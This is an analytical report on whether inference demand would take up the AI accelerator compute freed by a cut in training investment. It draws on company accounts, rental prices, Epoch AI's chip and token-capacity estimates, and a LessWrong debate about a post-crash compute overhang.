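# Whether inference demand would absorb the compute freed by a cut in AI training investment

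## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that develop large AI models use accelerators, chips that carry out huge numbers of multiplications in parallel, for both training and inference. The most common accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, its weights, until the model does well on very large amounts of data. Inference runs a trained model to produce output, such as a chat answer or computer code. Training earns nothing by itself. A developer pays for it, often with investors' money, in the hope that the next model will sell, so a nervous board can cut this spending quickly, but the chips would still exist after the cut.

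According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and over that year it split its compute roughly equally between building models and inference. If OpenAI halved the model-building part, it would free a little over 400,000 H100-equivalents. The question is who would use those chips the next month, and at what price. Customers who had been waiting for capacity might take them at the old rent. Or the rent might have to fall to attract users, and one of them might be another developer that never stopped training. If other developers did take the chips at a lower rent, that would weaken the case that a funding crash slows AI development, because they could get more compute for the same money.

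(An H100-equivalent is a unit for adding up different chips. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains, the institute divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, on paper, by the figure for Nvidia's H100. Memory and networking don't enter into it, so two fleets of equal size on this measure may differ in how well they serve users.)

### Where training ends and inference begins

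From here on, "research compute" means all the compute a developer uses to build models. Most of it goes to testing ideas at smaller scale, generating artificial training data, and training models that the developer never releases. The final training run then produces the released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that such runs took between about 10 and 23 percent of research compute spending at the three developers it could examine. Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis gave a similar picture for the largest developers in an August 2026 interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*: about 50 percent of compute for research, 10 percent for developing the actual model, and 40 percent for inference. A developer that halves its training budget could therefore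 drop experiments instead of cancelling its next model.

Inference has two stages. In prefill, the model reads the input in parallel, and in decode, it writes the output one token at a time. A token is a piece of text, and developers count and price input and output in tokens. Serving is inference that a developer runs for outside users, paying or free. Developers also run inference for themselves, a good deal of it as part of training.

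Reinforcement learning is the clearest case. The developer gives a model a problem, such as a programming task, and the model writes many attempts, called rollouts. A grader, often a program that runs the code and checks the result, scores the attempts, and the training algorithm then changes the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Writing the rollouts is inference, and only the weight update resembles training in the older sense. Denain and Wu therefore assume that reinforcement learning uses a smaller fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic rate than ordinary pre-training does. Developers also use inference to produce artificial training data and to run research agents, which are models that write code and run experiments for the developer's own staff.

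Patel expects this internal share to grow. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he predicted that most of the leading developers' compute would go to forward passes for training. (A forward pass runs data through the model once, and inference consists of these passes.) Customers don't pay for the passes used in training, so if he is right, the common forecast that "most compute will go to inference" could come true while the share that serves customers shrinks.

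A cut in training would also remove the demand from rollouts and the agents' experiments, so counting all the tokens a company generates, including internal ones, overstates the demand left to absorb the freed chips. Some serving of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models takes place on chips that cloud partners control. Epoch AI notes that the developer may be unable to move that compute to research, so the boundary between research and serving depends partly on contracts.

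### What would count as absorption

Absorption means that the freed compute finds paying inference work at or near the price that held before the cut. A training overhang means that there is surplus compute so cheap that developers who are still training can buy much more of it than before with the same budget. Two measurements bear on which of these has happened: the rent for an hour of a given chip, and utilisation, here the share of available hours in which the chips do paid work. (Engineers also use "utilisation" for the fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic that a job achieves. A chip can be busy all day and score badly on that.)

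Utilisation alone is a poor test of whether the freed compute creates an overhang. An owner who has already bought a chip does better to rent it out at anything above the cost of power and upkeep than to leave it idle, so almost any chip will be used if the rent is low enough. If rents halve and cheap chatbots fill every server, utilisation is perfect, but a developer that is still training can rent twice as much compute for the same money. That is an overhang, even though inference has absorbed the surplus. A developer could also use the freed chips to loosen the limits on its free users, which would keep the chips busy without bringing in any new paying customers.

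Price alone can also mislead. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it, so a developer might leave servers idle while the quoted rent stays the same. The freed compute would not have been absorbed, even though rivals would have no cheap compute to rent. Evidence of absorption therefore requires both a steady price and heavily used chips.

How far the price of compute must fall before all the freed chips are used depends on price elasticity, the percentage rise in the quantity demanded when the price falls by one percent. "Much more compute" has no sharp threshold. If rent falls by 10 percent, a developer can get about 11 percent more compute on the same budget, which would hardly change anyone's plans, but a 40 percent fall would get them about two-thirds more.

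Rental prices in late 2026 show why the price test needs care. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* put the rent of an Nvidia B300 at $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 in late November, a fall of 7 percent. A year earlier the rent had been $4.55, so a developer renting in November 2026 still got far less compute for its money than it would have in 2025. The fall was also caused by new US export rules, not by a cut in training investment. Asian data centres had lost their Chinese customers because of the rules, and the owners were trying to find American ones.

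The choice of price also matters. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天*, relaying a report by The Information, said the on-demand rent of Nvidia's B200 fell 8.8 percent between 8 and 24 November. In the same report, one executive at an inference provider said that multi-year rents for some advanced chips had dropped by 30 to 40 percent within weeks, but the head of another company described a fall of up to 20 percent. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts, so the multi-year price is probably the better indicator of a training overhang, though it is harder to observe.

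A surplus can also exist alongside a shortage. In November, The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported that companies that serve models on leased servers were finding it harder to get enough capacity. At the end of that month, its *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". Spare chips may be in the wrong country or under the wrong contract for the people who want them.

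### Three ways to cut training

The answer may depend on why the training stopped, and it helps to keep three cases apart.

In a *budget shift*, one developer decides that its chips will earn more outside training, so it uses them to serve its own customers or rents them out. SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, rents capacity to Anthropic and Google on a large scale. Smaller firms seem to be renting out chips too. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, from December 2026, cites brokers who described AI startups with more servers than they could use. One broker, whom World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* also cites, had expected developers to start renting out their clusters whenever they were not training new models on them.

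Freed compute is easiest to absorb after a budget shift, because everyone else is still buying. The amount freed is also small relative to the whole market. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so half of its research compute would be around 3 percent of the world total. However, stable prices and busy chips don't prove that inference absorbed the freed compute, because the new user may be training on it. For example, when SpaceX's chips go to Anthropic, Anthropic may well use them for training.

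In a *training pause*, developers stop some or all training, by choice or because a government requires it, while their customers carry on as before. OpenAI's two-week halt to some of its training in August 2026 is a small example. An industry-wide pause tests inference demand more cleanly than a budget shift does, because rival developers can't take the freed chips for training. A short pause is a weaker test, because a developer that plans to resume training won't commit its chips to other uses for three years.

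Regulation can also affect the price of compute through both demand and supply. Patel pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if rules keep developers from releasing their best models, revenue per unit of compute rises more slowly, and so does the amount developers can pay for chips. He also expects state limits on building data centres to reduce supply and raise costs. If a government did all of this at once, the price record would be very hard to interpret.

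In a *general retreat*, investors withdraw and customers cut back at the same time. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts* observed that talk of an AI crash had moved from whether to when, and cited a Bank of England warning of a "sudden correction". This is the hardest test for absorption because whatever stops the training also hits the work that is supposed to take over the chips, which is unharmed in the other two cases. Startups that buy inference with venture capital lose their funding along with the developers, and companies that had been experimenting with AI tools reconsider what they spend on them. Benedict Evans wrote in *Ways to think about token pricing* in July 2026 that it was unclear how much of the recent surge in use had a return that a finance director could measure.

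Harvard Gazette (2025) reported a stronger version of the worry in December 2025, that the companies renting data centres were unprofitable and had no short-term way to cover the cost of compute, while much of the construction was financed with debt. Part of this is out of date, since Patel says that Anthropic began to turn a profit in the second quarter of 2026 and that OpenAI might follow in the third. But profits earned while customers are spending freely are weak evidence of what those customers would do in a slump.

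### Who expects what

An exchange on LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI safety, contains an early and fairly explicit argument that compute would become cheap. On 1 April 2025, Remmelt (2025) argued in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* that a crash would weaken the AI companies and that campaigners should prepare to use it to restrict them. A commenter, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that companies can cut training and research spending quickly, whereas the worldwide build-out for inference costs much more and needs years of use to pay for itself. A slowdown would therefore mostly hurt the cloud companies, and it "makes compute cheap due to oversupply".

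Remmelt conceded having overlooked this and drew a conclusion that is hard to reconcile with the original post. If user demand slips, or various companies stop training, prices slump and the remaining research teams get cheap compute for at least the three years that the GPUs last. No longer under pressure to ship products, those researchers might turn to new architectures that need less compute and data. Remmelt also quoted the venture firm Sequoia Capital, which had made much the same forecast and welcomed the lower prices because cheap GPUs would help startups.

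Remmelt's sentence joins "user demand slips" and "companies stop training" with an "and/or", but they are different events. The argument is strongest if both happen. If companies cut only training, Nesov's own premise weakens the argument, because the chips released would add only modestly to inference capacity if the build-out for inference is much larger than the one for training.

The opposing view comes mostly from analysts writing a year later, in a tighter market. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026) reported in April that Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia thought AI companies were running out of capacity and could earn more if they had more of it. OpenAI had scaled back Sora, its video generator, to free compute for its core services. Epoch AI thought a compute crunch was likely, with demand for tokens growing perhaps tenfold a year,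 though it called its estimates highly uncertain. A July 2026 piece from the Dwarkesh Podcast argues more generally that smarter models earn more from the same chip, so the chip's rent should rise.

The claim that inference would absorb the surplus extends these analysts' view. None of them was responding to the LessWrong commenters or trying to predict what would follow a training cut. Patel describes the most concrete mechanism. He says compute costs $10 to $15 million per megawatt, and almost anyone can earn more than that by renting a rack of current Nvidia chips, downloading an open-weight model such as Kimi (one whose developer publishes the weights), and selling access through an online marketplace. If so, freed chips could earn money this way even if no leading developer wanted them. It is unclear whether this would still be profitable if several hundred thousand chips were put to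 the same use at once.

A more basic problem with inferring absorption from a shortage is that all these observations date from a time when developers were bidding for chips to train on. Patel himself believes that the leading developers were sending a growing share of their new compute to research over the summer of 2026. If demand for training is what pushes up the price, a cut in training would remove the cause of the scarcity, and rental prices could fall a long way before inference absorbed the freed compute. Galabov's evidence is better here, because a company that shuts down one product to keep another running is short of compute for customers.

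Participants in the LessWrong thread also disagreed about whether inference demand would last if training investment fell. Knight Lee expected people to go on using AI as much as before, even if many AI companies failed. Remmelt thought that users get bored of a product that has stopped improving, and Polar sketched a loop in which model progress slows, investors stop paying, developers cut costs, and progress slows further. On Polar's view, a training cut drives some customers away after a delay, so chips moved to inference in the first month might be idle again a year later.

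## What company accounts show about the split between research and serving

Whether customers could absorb the compute freed by a training cut depends partly on how much they already use. If a developer spends twice as much on research compute as on serving, halving research frees as much compute as all its customers now use, so serving has to double to fill the gap. If the split is even, serving has to grow by half, and if research takes only a third of the total, serving has to grow by a quarter. All of these ratios have been cited, and the accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic are the best evidence for choosing among them.

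### OpenAI from 2024 to 2026

The OpenAI figures come from leaked documents that the company gave investors in September 2024. They put that year's compute costs at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the last quarter projected. The research figure was amortised, meaning that OpenAI spread a larger outlay over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the outlay $2 billion, and estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute, including training, and roughly $2 billion on inference. Inference was therefore a little over a quarter of the total.

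OpenAI spent about equally on research and serving in 2025. Its reported cloud bill was $16.3 billion, of which Epoch AI assigns about $8 billion to research. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts the cost of inference at $8.4 billion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which relays a report by The Information on internal documents, the cost of running models quadrupled that year. Demand for ChatGPT and for OpenAI's API (which lets other companies' software use its models) exceeded expectations, so the company had to buy more expensive capacity at short notice. Serving can therefore take up a lot of extra compute within a year, at least when customers are arriving that fast.

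Audited accounts cast some doubt on the even split. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* published numbers from OpenAI's audited financial documents, which the Financial Times verified independently. In 2025 OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, $17.2 billion, of which it booked $10.59 billion as research and development, $6.05 billion as cost of revenue and $0.53 billion as sales and marketing. If all of this bought compute, and the marketing item paid for serving free users, serving took only 38 percent. But the payments can't be an exact record of compute, because they exceed the whole cloud bill in Epoch AI's estimate, and OpenAI had begun to rent from other suppliers, whose chips may have done a different mix of work. Serving's share seems to be between 38 and 50 percent.

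These figures probably leave out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks this fleet may be up to about a quarter the size of OpenAI's own. If it is at that upper limit, and OpenAI splits its own compute evenly between research and serving, serving would make up 60 percent of all the compute devoted to OpenAI's models. But OpenAI doesn't control Microsoft's chips, so they don't affect how much compute a cut in OpenAI's research would free.

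Only plans are public for 2026. Early in the year OpenAI expected to spend $32 billion on training, according to The Decoder, and Sacra gives a projection of $14.1 billion for inference. The two projections may date from different months, but they add up to $46 billion, close to the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI says OpenAI committed to spend on compute. Research takes about 70 percent of the $46 billion, so OpenAI meant to reverse the previous year's shift towards serving, though it may not have done so. In December, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that spending had accelerated sharply in the second half. The early forecast for cash burn had been $25 billion, and either research or unexpected customers could account for the $20 billion difference.

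### What the research money buys

Little of the research money goes to final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate the share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Both are far smaller than OpenAI, with research compute budgets of $216 million and $141 million respectively.

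Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. If it used 65,000 chips for 125 days at roughly the going rate of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $390 million, less than a tenth of the year's spending on research compute.

The rest is so large because a frontier developer doesn't know which ideas will work at scale and has to test many of them. A company further behind can skip some of this testing by learning what worked from publications and rumours, or by training on a leader's outputs. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

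A research cut would fall mostly on experiments. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because chips sit idle between jobs and while engineers debug failed ones. The same chips could do more computation under a steady customer load than they did in research, so dollar figures may understate how much serving capacity a cut would release.

### Anthropic's filing

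Anthropic's numbers are firmer than OpenAI's because they come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, which a company must file with the regulator before selling shares to the public in the United States. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* reports from the filing that revenue rose from $1.163 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, while compute and infrastructure spending rose from $2.33 billion to $8.945 billion. Only $2.38 billion of the 2026 compute and infrastructure spending appears as cost of revenue, which is the cost of running Anthropic's model, Claude, for paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving these customers took at most 27 percent of compute, down from 44 percent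 a year before.

Revenue, total compute and cost of revenue are Anthropic's own figures. Companies normally file half-year accounts unaudited, so it is safest to treat these as unaudited, and Anthropic warns on the cover that the prospectus is "not complete and may be changed". Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million for the half-year, leaving at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's internal use of Claude. Free users also count as serving, so a better upper limit for the serving share is about 34 percent, compared with 49 percent a year earlier.

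| Company and period | Research compute | Serving | Serving share | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | $1.8bn | about 26% | Investor documents, partly projected, adjusted by Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8bn | about $8bn | about 50% | Press reports, used by Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, 2025 | $10.59bn | $6.05bn, or $6.57bn with marketing | 35–38% | Leaked audited accounts, published by Zitron |
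| OpenAI, 2026 | $32bn | $14.1bn | about 31% | Projections, via The Decoder and Sacra |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least $1.20bn | $1.02bn, plus up to $0.12bn for free users | at most 44%, or 49% with free users | Filing for paid serving, Tom's Hardware's estimates for the rest |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93bn | $2.38bn, plus up to $0.64bn for free users | at most 27%, or 34% with free users | Filing for paid serving, Tom's Hardware's estimates for the rest |

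The two companies' rows aren't strictly comparable. When Amazon or Google sells access to Claude, Anthropic pays for the compute and books all the revenue, so its serving figure includes the chips used for those sales. OpenAI's figure leaves out chips of this kind. Including them raises Anthropic's serving share, but it is still lower than OpenAI's.

Anthropic's compute bill grew by $6.6 billion between the two half-years. Tom's Hardware's estimates imply that about $4.7 billion of the increase, over 70 percent, went to research and internal use. Anthropic says in the filing that customers wanted more compute than it had over the same period. It also says it runs its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", but it doesn't disclose how it divides them. If this is accurate, a research cut at Anthropic would free chips in a pool that already serves customers, and the company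 wouldn't need to find someone else to rent them.

Anthropic would need a lot more customers, however. Half of $5.93 billion is about $3 billion per half-year, roughly what Anthropic spent on all its users, paying and free. It took in almost $7 for every dollar it spent serving paying customers, so it could sell the additional output at much lower prices and still cover the rent of the chips. The accounts can't show how much more people would buy at those prices.

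The accounts also can't show why the serving share is so low. A limited supply of chips may be restricting how much Claude can be used, in which case waiting customers would quickly use the freed chips. Or Claude may now need so little compute that serving its customers takes few chips, in which case many of the freed ones would sit idle or go at a discount. A fourteenfold rise in revenue alongside a 2.3-fold rise in serving costs is consistent with both explanations.

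There is decent evidence that compute is in short supply. When demand exceeds capacity, Anthropic buys short-term compute, which it says usually costs more per unit. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly regard Anthropic as a competitor and have been unwilling to provide all the capacity it wants. But a company that is about to sell shares has a reason to stress unmet demand. Anthropic also said that Opus 5.5, released in September, cut the cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency. A seller with far more demand than it could meet would ordinarily raise its price, although competition or newly delivered chips might explain the lower one.

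The shortage is probably real, but its size is unknown. If unmet demand equaled 10 percent of current serving, it would fill only about a tenth of the chips Anthropic freed by halving research, at least until lower prices increased demand.

The total is also a poor guide to current demand. Anthropic links its rising revenue per dollar of compute to buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the capacity it had in early 2026 reflects what it expected in late 2024 or early 2025. It has since committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars more. The half-year figures also average over a period of fast change, and the split in June may have been quite different from the split in January. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cited reports that Anthropic's compute spending would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second.

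### From dollars to chips

A more general weakness of company accounts is that they show spending, not chip-hours. In 2025 Anthropic reportedly spent 42 percent as much on cloud compute as OpenAI did, yet it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's data-centre power at the end of the year, according to an internal OpenAI memo. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or may pay less because it relies on Google's and Amazon's own chips. Price differences can also distort the split between research and serving within one company. If the expensive capacity that OpenAI bought in a hurry in 2025 mostly served customers, serving took up a smaller share of OpenAI's chips than of its compute spending.

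The company accounts cover only two companies and report spending in dollars. Epoch AI's estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025 are the best available source on chips across the industry, and they cover research, training and inference together.

| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
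| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are wide because each lab shares chips with the rest of a large company. Google's chief financial officer said around half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. Cloud rents chips to outside customers, including Anthropic, but it also runs Google's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind and its models used about 35 percent of the Cloud half and 57 percent of the other half. That makes 46 percent of the total, with a plausible range of 32 to 67 percent.

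Meta's AI lab competes for GPUs with the company's recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements each person sees. In offhand remarks on a podcast, some analysts estimated that these systems used 50 to 60 percent of Meta's GPUs in mid-2025. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for the lab's share runs from a third to four-fifths, and it is this wide because nobody outside the company knows the actual figure.

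These other uses could also absorb chips. If Meta cut its frontier research, it could give the chips to its recommenders, which support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year. SemiAnalysis believes that larger recommenders still bring good returns. Google could offer its chips to Cloud customers. Neither move requires new chatbot or coding-tool users, so a forecast of language-model demand would leave out some of the chips that could be absorbed. Public evidence doesn't show how quickly Meta's returns would fall if it added several hundred thousand chips at once.

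### The claim that inference is two-thirds of compute

The trade press often reports a larger share for inference, which would seem to make the freed compute much easier to absorb. Knight (2026), in *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment*, quoted Cameron McCaskill, head of sales at the chip maker Positron, who said that about two-thirds of AI workloads are now inference, up from 15 percent in 2023. On that ratio, halving training would free a sixth of AI compute.

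A year earlier, in late 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte had forecast the same fraction, with inference accounting for roughly two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026, up from a third in 2023 and half in 2025. Its only reference for these figures is an opinion article, the World Economic Forum's *Scaling AI without breaking the grid* (2025), by the chief executive of SambaNova, another chip maker. He wrote that training had outweighed inference by about two to one in 2023, cited an "emerging consensus" that the two would be roughly equal in 2025, and expected inference to exceed training from 2026. He offered no data and no figure for 2026, so Deloitte appears to have extrapolated its own from the earlier years.

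The two-thirds figure is a forecast that people now repeat as fact, and Deloitte's source contains no measurement to support it. McCaskill may have had his own source, since his figure of 85 percent for training in 2023 doesn't match the two-to-one ratio. His company and SambaNova both sell chips for inference, so both gain if buyers believe inference dominates.

Other forecasters expect a slower shift. McKinsey's *The future AI workload* projects that inference will make up a little over 40 percent of all data-centre demand in 2030, measured in gigawatts and including non-AI work. That is roughly 56 percent of AI demand. Working back from McKinsey's growth rate of 35 percent a year gives about 44 percent in 2025. McKinsey's share for 2030 is therefore lower than Deloitte's for 2026.

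The two-thirds figure could still be right for the world as a whole, because most chips are outside the leading labs. If the five developers hold 38 percent of the stock (derived in the next part) and use a third to a half of it for serving, inference would have to take between 77 and 87 percent of everyone else's compute for the figure to hold. That is possible, since much of that compute runs recommenders and open-weight models. But Meta also trains its recommenders on thousands of GPUs, and many smaller developers train their own models. It is also unclear whether these forecasts count rollouts as inference, and rollouts would stop along with the training.

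### The size of the freed block

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts the world's operating stock at about 16 million at the end of 2025, so the five developers used about 38 percent of it. If research took between half and two-thirds of their compute, as the accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic roughly indicate, halving that research would free between 1.5 and 2.0 million H100-equivalents, about 10 to 13 percent of the world's operating stock.

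Each input is uncertain. If the errors in the five estimates are independent of one another, the true sum probably lies between about 5 and 7.5 million, and the freed block between 8 and 16 percent. The 16 million is itself an assumption about how long owners take to install chips. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI gets 16 million operating with a delay of one quarter, but only 12 million with a delay of two. The smaller stock would raise the central estimate to between 13 and 17 percent. (It would rise by less in practice, because slower installation would also reduce the estimates for Google and Meta.)

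The research share is the weakest input because it is based on only two companies. DeepMind's share may well be higher, since SemiAnalysis estimated that its training alone used roughly 40 percent of Google's compute, and Epoch AI's median estimate for all of DeepMind's uses, including serving, is only 46 percent. The share for Meta and SpaceX is a guess. If research took three-quarters of the compute at all five developers, halving research compute would free 14 percent of the world's stock. An industry-wide cut would free even more, because the calculation leaves out all smaller developers.

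The developers' shares of the world's compute have also changed since the end of 2025. Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple their compute during 2026 while the world's stock tripled. If that happened, and the other three developers also tripled theirs, the five would hold about 44 percent of the world's stock by the end of 2026, and the compute freed by a cut in training would be 11 to 15 percent of it.

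Anthropic on its own would need to double its serving, but if the freed chips could go to anyone, all other uses of AI compute together would have to grow by only 12 to 17 percent to take them. The freed chips amount to 10 to 13 percent of the world's stock, which tripled in 2025. At that pace, the stock grows by that much in four to six weeks.

That comparison overstates how easily other users could absorb the freed compute, because the developers' research took a good part of the growth. After a cut, chips already on order would keep arriving, and other users would have to take those meant for research. If the world's stock tripled again in the year after the cut, and research stayed at half its pre-cut level instead of tripling too, other users would have to absorb an additional 16 to 21 percent of the tripled stock.

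## What token counts and capacity estimates show about demand

Whether other users would take the freed chips depends on how fast their demand is growing. If the world's stock of AI chips triples in the year after a cut and research stays at half its former level, other uses have to grow by a factor of 3.6 to 3.9, instead of three, to keep every chip in use. Token use seems to be growing far faster, at about tenfold a year according to a May 2026 estimate by Epoch AI. But the compute needed per token varies widely, so demand for chips may not be growing as fast as token use.

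### How many tokens the chips could produce

Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens per second existing chips could produce. The estimate appeared in a newsletter series that Epoch AI describes as its authors' own views. It assumes that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips run a single model. At the end of 2025 there were 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, which together made up about 40 percent of the world's AI compute. The model is Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's index. It has a trillion weights and uses about 32 billion of them for each token.

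Epoch AI considered three kinds of request, each with 1,000 tokens of output. A request with 8,000 tokens of input represents general use, one with 25,000 is typical of coding agents, and one with 128,000 represents a long agent session. Every user had to receive at least 35 tokens per second.

For each kind of request, Epoch AI calculated how long the chips take to do the arithmetic and how long they take to move data out of memory. The two can overlap, so the slower one determines the total time. When a rack of 72 GB200s serves n users at once with short requests, the arithmetic takes about 1.5n milliseconds and moving the data takes about 869 + 0.5n milliseconds. The 869 milliseconds is the time it takes to read all the weights a thousand times, once per output token, and each read serves all n users. Adding users therefore raises the rack's total output until n reaches about 870. Beyond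 that, the arithmetic takes longer than moving the data, and the rack can't produce more than about 670,000 tokens per second.

Real systems are slower. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which seems to have the same core design. In the best fit, the chips ran at 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated memory speed, and lost 5 milliseconds at each step. This lowered the estimate for a rack to about 400,000 tokens per second. Across all the racks, Epoch AI estimates 20 billion output tokens per second for short requests, 6 billion for medium ones and 500 million for long ones.

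The benchmark runs used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the 400,000 figure is an extrapolation. Epoch AI's estimate for long requests also treats each request as a single turn, which means the chips process all 128,000 input tokens from scratch. In practice, an agent mostly resends text that the system has already processed, and the server can keep the results in memory (caching). Real capacity for agents is therefore probably above 500 million, though the memory needed for caching also limits capacity. SemiAnalysis, which runs the benchmark, has since added traffic from real coding agents because single-turn requests were unrealistic.

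### Traffic at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's article forecast a compute crunch, but by its own estimates capacity was well above traffic. Google had said that it processed 1.2 billion tokens per second. The newsletter Exponential View estimated that all providers together processed 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or about 5 billion per second. Epoch AI concluded that the GB200s and GB300s could serve all of this traffic with a model the size of Kimi K2.6, as long as the requests were short or medium in length.

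Even this comparison overstates demand, because it measures all tokens processed against the capacity to produce output tokens. Epoch AI thinks Google's count very likely includes input tokens. If Exponential View's count does too, only a small part of the 5 billion is output, and the chips had spare capacity even for long requests.

| Input and output tokens per request | Capacity, output tokens per second | World traffic if all requests had this form, output tokens per second | Share of capacity |
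|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 560 million | 3% |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 190 million | 3% |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 39 million | 8% |

The estimated surplus depends heavily on which model is assumed. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as Kimi's developer did for K2.6, and Epoch AI believes GPT-5.5 is significantly larger. If the average token took five times as much compute as a Kimi token, and real systems reached only half the estimated speed, the 8 percent would become almost 80 percent. But many of Google's tokens are search summaries, which don't need a trillion-weight model. Many of the chips were also busy with research. Still, the traffic at the end of 2025 is poor evidence that customers wanted another tenth of the world's compute. The argument that inference would absorb the freed compute has to rely on growth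 in demand, and on agents whose long requests take much more compute than a chat.

Epoch AI also estimated potential demand from software engineers, about 14 million of whom use AI daily. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, including about a million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend $300 a day on AI, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If all 14 million engineers used AI at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. Epoch AI noted that the chips would struggle to supply this if the requests were long.

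The upper figure is hard to believe as demand at current prices. If 14 million engineers each spent $300 a day for 250 working days a year, they would spend about $1 trillion a year. The lower figure, 200 million, reflects what Meta's staff actually used, but it assumes medium-length requests. Capacity for requests of that length was 6 billion, or 30 times as much. If Meta's requests were long, the same 60 trillion tokens would contain about a fifth as much output, and the lower figure would fall to about 40 million, against a capacity of 500 million for long requests.

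### Growth in demand and in capacity

Google's and Exponential View's token counts both grew roughly tenfold in a year. Epoch AI expected the capacity to serve a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year. At those rates, traffic would gain on capacity by a factor of about three each year. It would catch up in about a year if it began at a third of capacity, or in a little over two years if it began at 8 percent. Nobody knows the starting share well enough to say which case an investor who cut training in 2026 would face.

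Epoch AI's later work suggests that capacity is growing faster for the longest requests. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity, the basis of H100-equivalents, grew only 2.6-fold. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) adds that the estimate covers all AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2026, with a 90 percent range of 4.2 to 5.1. The estimate assumes requests with 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones, which is closer to how agents work than the May estimate was. By this measure, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, a previous-generation chip.

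If tokens still grow tenfold, the ratio of agent traffic to capacity now about doubles each year instead of tripling. That weakens the case for absorption by agents, where it had looked strongest. But the 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity may not last. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next generation to improve on the GB300 by a factor of only 2.2. When Epoch AI checked its estimate against Kimi K3, the GB300's real throughput was about half the predicted figure. An error of that size changes the estimated level of capacity, but it changes the growth rate only if older chips fall short by a different proportion.

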